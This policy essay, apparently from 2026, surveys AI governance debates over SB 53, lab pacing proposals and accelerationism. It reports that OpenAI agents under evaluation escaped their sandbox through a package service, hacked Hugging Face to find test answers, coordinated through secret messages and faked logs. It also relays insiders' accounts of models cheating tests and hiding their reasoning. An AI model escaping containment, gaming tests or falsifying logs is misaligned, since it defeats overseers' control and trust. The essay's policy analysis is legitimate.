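In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

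METR and Redwood Research investigated afterward. About 1,200 AI agents had found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

SB 53 had been in force for six months, but a state emergency official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, except during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a stricter official might have argued that the exception didn't apply. The official would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

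The public therefore depended on what companies chose to disclose. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, though it had detected irregularities more than a month earlier. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed their own incidents. This is a problem for the reformers' theory, because the evidence that alarmed politicians came from Hugging Face and from voluntary disclosures, not from the transparency law.

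Voluntary disclosure also gives companies an incentive to stay quiet, because a lab that admits to an escape invites investigations and lawsuits it might otherwise never face. Compulsory reporting would make staying quiet riskier, which is a good reason to widen SB 53's definition of an incident.

The law's other duties have had little more effect so far. OpenAI published its framework in May and committed to giving each new model a risk rating in four categories, including loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without those ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53. OpenAI is "confident" that it complies, and it did assess the models under a different internal framework. The Midas Project points out that that framework has no category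 for loss of control. If a court found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million for them.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53.

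Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, that it ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks, and that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This suggests that a narrow reporting duty can miss many incidents.

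### From alarm to legislation

The incidents did change some minds. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Republican officials also took up the issue. Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama's issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

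Newsom went furthest, ordering state agencies on September 18 to recommend changes to the law, including a kill switch and outside evaluators, two ideas from the bill he had vetoed. He also asked how to make companies report loss-of-control incidents like the recent hacks. The agencies had until November 16, and their recommendations could be the basis for a special legislative session, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

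By then Newsom had signed bills on independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). His office describes them as the nation's first standards for outside audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). But standards for auditors do little for frontier safety unless labs have to hire auditors, and the September order treated that requirement as a change the state still needed to make.

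Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation through an AI safety institute. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and it could still preempt the states' AI laws.

So the theory is partly right. Within weeks, a frightening incident reopened a question that Newsom had closed two years earlier. But by mid-November it had led mostly to investigations, a lawsuit and a request for recommendations.

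Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill. A former OpenAI employee estimates that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. An annual audit probably wouldn't have found a software flaw that nobody knew about, but it might well have found the poor monitoring that Bonta alleges.

### Do weak rules make dangerous work respectable?

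People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone may see a law that mainly requires developers to publish plans as worse than no law, because companies can then claim that the government is supervising them and legislators can feel that they have dealt with the problem.

These critics have a good example in SB 53. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies to choose their rules, as long as they follow them. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which wants a halt, found that four labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already weakened or dropped commitments to stop work when a model came close to specified dangers.

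Reformers can reply that strengthening a weak law is easier than starting with none. Newsom's office describes SB 53 as "designed to be updated", and his September order builds on the frameworks the law already requires. SB 53 also made OpenAI's own promises binding, which is the only reason the Midas Project could accuse the company of breaking the law. The reformers' argument holds if stronger duties arrive before the models that make them necessary. Advocates of a halt doubt that they will, and Amodei worries that even recent government action is at least a year behind the technology.

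### Rules written before the danger is clear

Other critics think legislators act too early. Amodei himself grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

SB 53's definition of an incident concentrates on deaths and catastrophes, but its first big test was a break-in that injured nobody. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations may also become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

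Still, the definition failed because it was too narrow, and waiting longer would not have helped the state learn about the hack. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, compares AI regulation to national security, where officials plan for an attack before it happens. The critics have a stronger case against expensive duties such as compulsory testing before release, because a badly designed test could delay useful models for months, whereas a flawed disclosure rule does much less harm.

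### Donors with ties to one lab

Justen lists close ties between Open Philanthropy, which funds the camp, and Anthropic, the camp's favorite company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei and joined the company in January 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna held a stake in Anthropic that grew to be worth more than $500 million and reportedly moved it into a separate nonprofit in early 2025.

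Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, and plans to spend substantial money promoting its own proposals. Wiener's campaign for Congress has benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars from Anthropic and OpenAI employees. Accelerationists see all this as regulatory capture at the expense of smaller rivals.

The laws don't fit that story very well. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from SB 53's penalties, and Anthropic's testing proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Compulsory testing could still favor big labs if lawmakers set the threshold too low, since large companies can absorb the cost more easily. The camp's allies also include labor groups, which have their own reasons to want rules for AI companies.

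The ties matter more for verification. "Trust but verify" needs people who can judge a lab's claims without depending on the lab or its investors, and few people have the skills. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could examine only what OpenAI let them see. New York's new office could be more independent, because developers will have to fund it but won't choose its staff.

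## Frontier labs and the case for building the technology oneself

Frontier labs build the systems that halt advocates want to stop and safety reformers want to regulate, yet several of their founders entered the business because they feared those systems. The labs don't form a camp of their own, since their leaders disagree about regulation and have changed their positions during 2026. But several of them share the theory of change that they can make AI safer by building it themselves, an approach open only to people with billions of dollars and a lot of chips.

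OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough, so it had to be at the cutting edge itself. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI then and later left to co-found Anthropic, where he relies on much the same argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a full statement of it, which comes down to four steps:

1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not a careful company takes part.
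2. How dangerous it is depends on how people build and govern it.
3. A company at the frontier can study the strongest models, show rivals that precautions are affordable, and get a hearing from governments.
4. So a careful company reduces the risk more by leading than by staying out.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. For example, whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully they train and inspect it.

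There is a good case for studying the strongest models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares research on the dangers of early models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But researchers who have access to a strong model don't need to work for a company that is trying to outsell its competitors. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators much the same access as its staff. If they can do good work with it, governments could require every lab to provide such access, and nobody would have to start another lab to do this research.

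### Do rivals copy safety practices?

Amodei calls his mechanism a "race to the top", by which he means giving competitors selfish reasons to adopt safety precautions. He stresses that he doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Rivals can use safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and frank reports about risk help the public judge the whole industry. Good practices also attract good staff. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

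He doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

Safety frameworks are better evidence that one lab's example can influence others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was asking labs for such policies at the time, and 16 companies promised to write them at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so it is hard to separate the effect of Anthropic's example from that of official pressure. Labs can also follow each other in loosening their policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI are both among the four labs that have weakened or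 dropped commitments to stop.

Outside evaluation is a newer test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the evaluator METR had begun to receive employee-like access. After a summer of alarming incidents, Anthropic and other companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised the White House that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. That pledge is looser than the arrangement Anthropic has made with METR.

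*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12 and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed the idea by that night. The push did not start with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a call for stronger safeguards and international coordination six days earlier, and lab employees had asked in July for tools to pace AI research.

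So there is decent evidence of a race to the top in documents and promises, but little evidence of one in steps that delay a company by months or lose it a lot of revenue. Anthropic took its own largest steps of this kind too recently for anyone to know whether others will match them.

### How Anthropic came to ask for a slowdown

Amodei's position changed a lot in six months. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for testing before release but didn't ask anyone to slow down. As evidence that the danger had arrived, he cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills threatened banks and other critical systems. He had earlier had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because he doubted detailed rules.

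Most of the June essay is about other things. Amodei proposed wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs. He suggested that taxes on AI companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a basic income if job losses became large and permanent. He also wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and he wanted democracies to share chips with each other while denying them to adversaries.

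Anthropic also said in June that it would support a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* says the proposal has few specifics. The company offered treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

By September, Amodei had two reasons to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents with greater abilities could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in the pause that people proposed in 2023, but with today's models he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His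 plan has three parts:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

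Anthropic committed to the first part on its own. In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a federal law. Lifland (2026) quotes and discusses them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Writes risk reports, several of which METR has reviewed |
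| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or outside organizations that they license | Works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for outsiders | Has begun giving a METR team this access |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
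| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment of models past certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a company trains a model on huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved it from November to January to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the trained numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei says no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

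The June proposal would have let the government block a model's release. The biggest change in the November version is that the government could also block internal training and use, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls a pause or halt "infeasible and undesirable".

### What the delays would buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. The group used its model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay some milestones. All the figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

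| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. Waiting periods would do more because they would apply repeatedly, but researchers would still keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay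 superintelligence by 37 days.

Judging the training delay by this estimate is a little unfair, since Anthropic wanted the time mainly for security and alignment, and six weeks of that work can be worthwhile even if progress barely slows. But the estimate is a fair test of the larger plan, because Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and in this model even the 60-day wait he wants required by law would gain about four months.

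Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is less polite and compares the race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He first thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

### OpenAI's case for release and competition

OpenAI has long had its own reason to build the technology. In a 2023 post on planning for advanced AI, Sam Altman argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one, so the company should release stronger systems in steps and let people and institutions adapt. He also said the leading efforts might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the computation used to create new models.

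OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman signed in November 2026, adds that commercial competition gives people choices and helps prevent a concentration of power. Anthropic's theory depends on a careful leading lab that others copy, while OpenAI's puts more weight on wide access and on rivals keeping each other in check, so it matters less which lab is ahead.

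The company has been less consistent about regulation, as its reversal on SB 53 showed. *What's Happening Now* reports that in June the company said democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, then pushed the company toward restraint. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but that only wider measures, including international ones, can make companies meet formal safety standards. Two days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI reported its progress in automating its research. According to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, the company's AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did.

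*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed such limits in November, with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does about as well as an even guess among ten possible next words. A company couldn't get around a perplexity limit with a more efficient algorithm, as it could with MIRI's caps on computation. But some kinds of training make a model much better at hacking or research, the abilities that worry people most, without lowering its perplexity.

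A week later Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI must keep building smarter AI but also limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This is a striking proposal from a lab, but it would matter more if they had named a level at which OpenAI would stop.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, publicly supported Amodei's September proposal, and the company had a safety framework well before any U.S. state required one. It has said less than Anthropic or OpenAI about what Congress should do.

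Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2025 letter for "personal superintelligence", powerful AI that individuals direct toward their own goals. His argument is closer to OpenAI's case for broad access than to Anthropic's position. Parekh doesn't list Zuckerberg among the executives who support pacing, but Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence lab in 2025, signed the July letter.

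Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and started xAI the same year. He has since backed SB 1047 and responded favorably to Amodei's September essay, while xAI, now part of SpaceX, has kept developing AI. His record fits the labs' argument well, since he would like everyone to slow down but would rather compete until they do.

### What lab employees fear

The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now has 1,386 signers. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the industry, saying that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Parekh (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's story in *OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay, & Asimov's Three Laws*.

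The disagreement had sharpened by November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

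The sources describe two technical problems. The companies train models by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. Researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it.

The sources are anonymous and the two companies employ thousands of people, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are. Still, the dissenters see the tests, and their fears match what Amodei and Pachocki have written under their own names. Several employees also told Mills that they expect executives to choose profit over safety.

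Another option under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only limited products based on them. This would seriously undermine OpenAI's theory, because the public can't adapt step by step to systems it never sees. It would also give a few companies abilities that nobody else has. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down even at a cost. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

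### A license to race

Almost any company can make the argument for building. Each founder can believe that the others are less careful, and each new lab gives the rest another reason to hurry. Amodei admits that a race to the top works best from the front, but that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic then draws its rivals into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward a standard of safety that he considers far too low. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place, and Amodei concedes that this would still work to some extent.

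Anthropic's defenders argue that very powerful AI is more likely to go well if Anthropic builds it. In a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley supposes that things go well about 80% of the time if Anthropic builds it and about 60% of the time if anyone else does. On those odds, stopping alone would be a mistake for Anthropic.

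The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the bet depends on. If Anthropic has a one-in-four chance of getting there first, its presence raises the odds of a good outcome from 60% to 65%. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the odds by more than five points whoever wins, the world would be better off without Anthropic. Amodei would answer that Anthropic improves its rivals' odds too, because they copy its precautions. So the question is whether the benefit of those precautions outweighs the harm from the time lost to competition. Nobody has measured either effect, and people at Anthropic have a strong interest in concluding that the benefit is larger.

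### Caution as a business strategy

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to go public and reportedly telling investors that its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. As the leader, Anthropic would benefit from a slower race with rules modeled on its existing practices. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was harsher about the June proposal, telling Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

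Some details count against this reading. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness, even if it obeyed every AI law. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than Congress in most areas. A firm that only wanted to lock in its lead would ask for protection from liability and a single national rule. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and its halt to general releases could well cost it sales.

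The training delay is harder to judge. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors saw the sacrifice as small.

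### Who should set the pace

Karpf's main objection is that an industry should not design its own oversight, which would hold even if Amodei had no commercial motive. His example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic, he argues, might do the same work as the staff for a fifth of the pay and would eventually apply for a job there. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few people and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

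Anthropic accepts part of this. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially, and METR will publish the results of its assessments. That helps with conflicts of interest but doesn't give METR any power.

Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June, Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block models, and had written that neither governments nor companies could safely be "fully entrusted" with AI. The second part of his September plan also can't go far without government help, because rivals who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Two months after Karpf's article, Amodei asked for a law requiring embedded evaluators.

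Karpf's warning still applies to how governments write such a law. Few officials understand frontier training, so they will borrow from companies' proposals, and a 14-day wait Anthropic chose for itself could become the figure everyone considers reasonable.

### The safety community's split over Anthropic

People who fear the same catastrophe disagree about whether Anthropic makes it less likely. Supporters say someone careful has to be in the lead, and they count each voluntary step as progress. Critics of the company include Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

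Much of the split comes from different guesses about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. If one or two extra years would be enough, as Amodei hopes, American companies could gain part of that time by using up some of their lead over Chinese models, which he estimates is at most 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, longer than any American lead, so he considers an agreement with China close to essential and criticizes Amodei for saying little about one in his November essay.

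The two men are closer on what to do if China refuses. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China's leaders were still determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to them. Amodei would keep building during negotiations, because he doesn't want to risk an authoritarian state building the technology first.

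## Investors and accelerationists

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but accelerationists think delay does harm because it postpones cures, economic growth and American strength. The accelerationist camp contains four positions that rest on different ideas and don't always lead to the same policy, though outsiders often describe it as one movement of rich technologists.

### Four positions

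Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an internet subculture. A pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff argues from physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more energy from its surroundings, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly good ways of doing so. Beff also cites a theorem from biology that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more, and concludes that regulation slows progress because it makes companies more alike. E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it does not require intelligence to stay human.

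Even if physics favors civilizations that use more energy, that doesn't mean anyone should want one. A reader of Beff's post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient so that the patient's nutrients can return to the universe. The biological argument also has a gap, because variety speeds up selection only if the population survives its failures, and halt advocates fear a failure that would kill everyone.

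Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), puts humans at the center of his philosophy, while Beff Jezos expects intelligence to leave biology behind and wants to speed that up. People often confuse their views because Andreessen lists Jezos among the "patron saints" of his own philosophy. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, that markets direct it best, that the human population could grow to 50 billion or more, and that machines work for people and always will. According to Hausenloy (2025), he has elsewhere called the fear that AI will kill humanity a "category error", on the grounds that AI is only math and code.

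The next year, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) made a narrower case in *The Little Tech Agenda*, which uses "Little Tech" to mean start-ups. They argue that dominant companies seek rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and so "pull the rope ladder up behind them". A person can accept this without believing that AI is safe or that technology solves every problem. The agenda also promises that their firm, a16z, will support politicians who back start-ups, oppose those who are against them and work in good faith with those in between, whatever their party or other views.

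Free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute defend permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try a new technology without asking first and that government should step in when someone does real harm. The principle applies to any technology, so it doesn't depend on AI being especially good. It also counts against government favors for industry. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) proposes a federal institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power and data, a request that a strict believer in free markets would find hard to defend.

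### The argument they share

1. AI's benefits are large, and delay costs lives.
2. Markets and existing law correct most harms.
3. New rules favor the companies that are already big.
4. So government should clear obstacles and punish misuse, and leave development alone.

Andreessen states the first premise most strongly. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His case against delay also requires that slowing down would barely reduce the risk of human extinction. As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year. A year's delay would then lead to 6 million more deaths. But if the delay also cut the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save an average of 8 million of the about 8 billion people now alive.

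Accelerationists therefore have to believe either that extinction is close to impossible, as Andreessen does, or that delay wouldn't prevent it, perhaps because China would build the same systems anyway. Many rules, such as SB 53's requirement to publish a safety plan, also do very little to delay benefits like new cancer drugs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues sum up the second premise as "Regulate harms, not AI model development." They point out that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law forbids using one to hurt someone. Statutes on fraud, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust already apply to AI, and lawmakers can fill any gaps. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack is good evidence for this, since it relies on older laws instead of SB 53.

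The hack also shows where the slogan fails. OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was testing its own models, so the harm came from development rather than from a customer misusing a product. Existing law also applies mostly after the damage is done, which is fine for fraud but not for a catastrophe that no company could pay for. The comparison to computers is selective, since federal law regulates in detail how airplanes are built.

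### Which rules would bind small firms?

The third premise has support well outside the venture capital industry. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) describes a British parliamentary report on AI that warned of regulatory capture and cited both a16z and the Open Markets Institute, a leading critic of corporate concentration. Perault is a16z's head of AI policy, but the alliance is real. Both groups had reason to worry because in 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft each floated ideas for a federal agency to govern AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, supports a new AI body in general but warned that licenses for large developers could create a "regulatory moat".

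A compliance team costs a large company a tiny share of its revenue, while some start-ups have no lawyer on staff, as Ramaswamy and colleagues note. Whether a rule burdens start-ups more than large companies depends on whom it covers. The table shows the estimated price of reaching each computing threshold, assuming that a company rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and runs them at half speed. The estimates exclude salaries and failed experiments.

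| Rule | Trigger | Chip rental to reach it | Start-ups it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, basic duties | 10^26 operations | About $110 million | Only those that train frontier models |
| SB 53, safety frameworks and fines | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | About $110 million | Almost none |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | About $110 million | Almost none |
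| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training cost above $100 million | About $100 million | Only the richest |
| MIRI's draft treaty, approval | 10^22 operations | About $11,000 | Many that train their own models |
| MIRI's draft treaty, prohibition | 10^24 operations | About $1.1 million | Any with ambitions to compete |

The state laws that accelerationists most often attack have little effect on Little Tech. The treaty would affect Little Tech, but it would also stop the largest companies, so it wouldn't be regulatory capture. A revenue threshold can even be too lenient. Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion in 2024 without selling a product. A lab like that could train a frontier model without facing SB 53's fines.

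The capture argument is stronger against other kinds of rules. A law for anyone who uses AI to screen job applicants could apply to a company of ten people, and different versions in many states would multiply the cost of complying. A fixed computing threshold covers smaller firms as chips get cheaper. A developer held liable for whatever others did with its model might stop letting start-ups build on it.

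a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* makes the broader complaint that government impedes entrepreneurs, and backs it with the fact that they and small businesses provide 46.4% of private-sector jobs in the United States. Most of those businesses will never train an AI model, so the figure says little about frontier rules.

### From argument to power

The camp's theory of change has five steps.

| Step | Why it should work | Where it stood in late 2026 |
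|---|---|---|
| Put allies in the executive branch | Agencies can drop or soften rules without Congress | Investors advise the president, but an intelligence official leads on AI |
| Pass one light federal standard | One rulebook costs less than fifty | Congress has not passed one |
| Speed up energy and data-center construction | AI needs more power and chips | Federal policy favors it, but some voters have rejected it |
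| Keep open-weight models legal | Start-ups can build without a big lab's permission | Federal policy encourages them |
| Make opposing lawmakers pay at the polls | Fear of defeat deters the rest | Allies built an operation worth more than $100 million |

The first step brought quick results. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for faster data center permits, encouraged open-weight models, and directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money.

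Much of this resembled what a16z had asked for in March. But the plan also called for federal evaluation of national-security risks in frontier models and for research on understanding and controlling AI. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, sees these parts as evidence that the tech right, his name for the accelerationists around Trump, could make a deal with safety advocates. He wants such a deal, so he has some reason to read the plan generously. Still, the plan is much milder than the manifesto.

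Neither document could override a state law, and only Congress could set the federal standard. Leicht thinks the tech right is weak in Congress because it gives Republicans money, expertise and credibility, but few voters. It wins on issues that most people ignore, and more people were starting to pay attention to AI. He has similar doubts about election spending. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, frightened lawmakers cheaply because hardly any voters cared about crypto, whereas many care about jobs, children and electricity bills.

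Voters have already complicated the third step. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that they approved bans or restrictions on data centers in November. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, sees the election partly as a rejection of the administration's accelerationism.

### After David Sacks

David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the *All-In* podcast, was Trump's first AI czar. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) sums up his approach as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. The job was limited to 130 days, which he spread over about a year. He left in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg sit on the same council.

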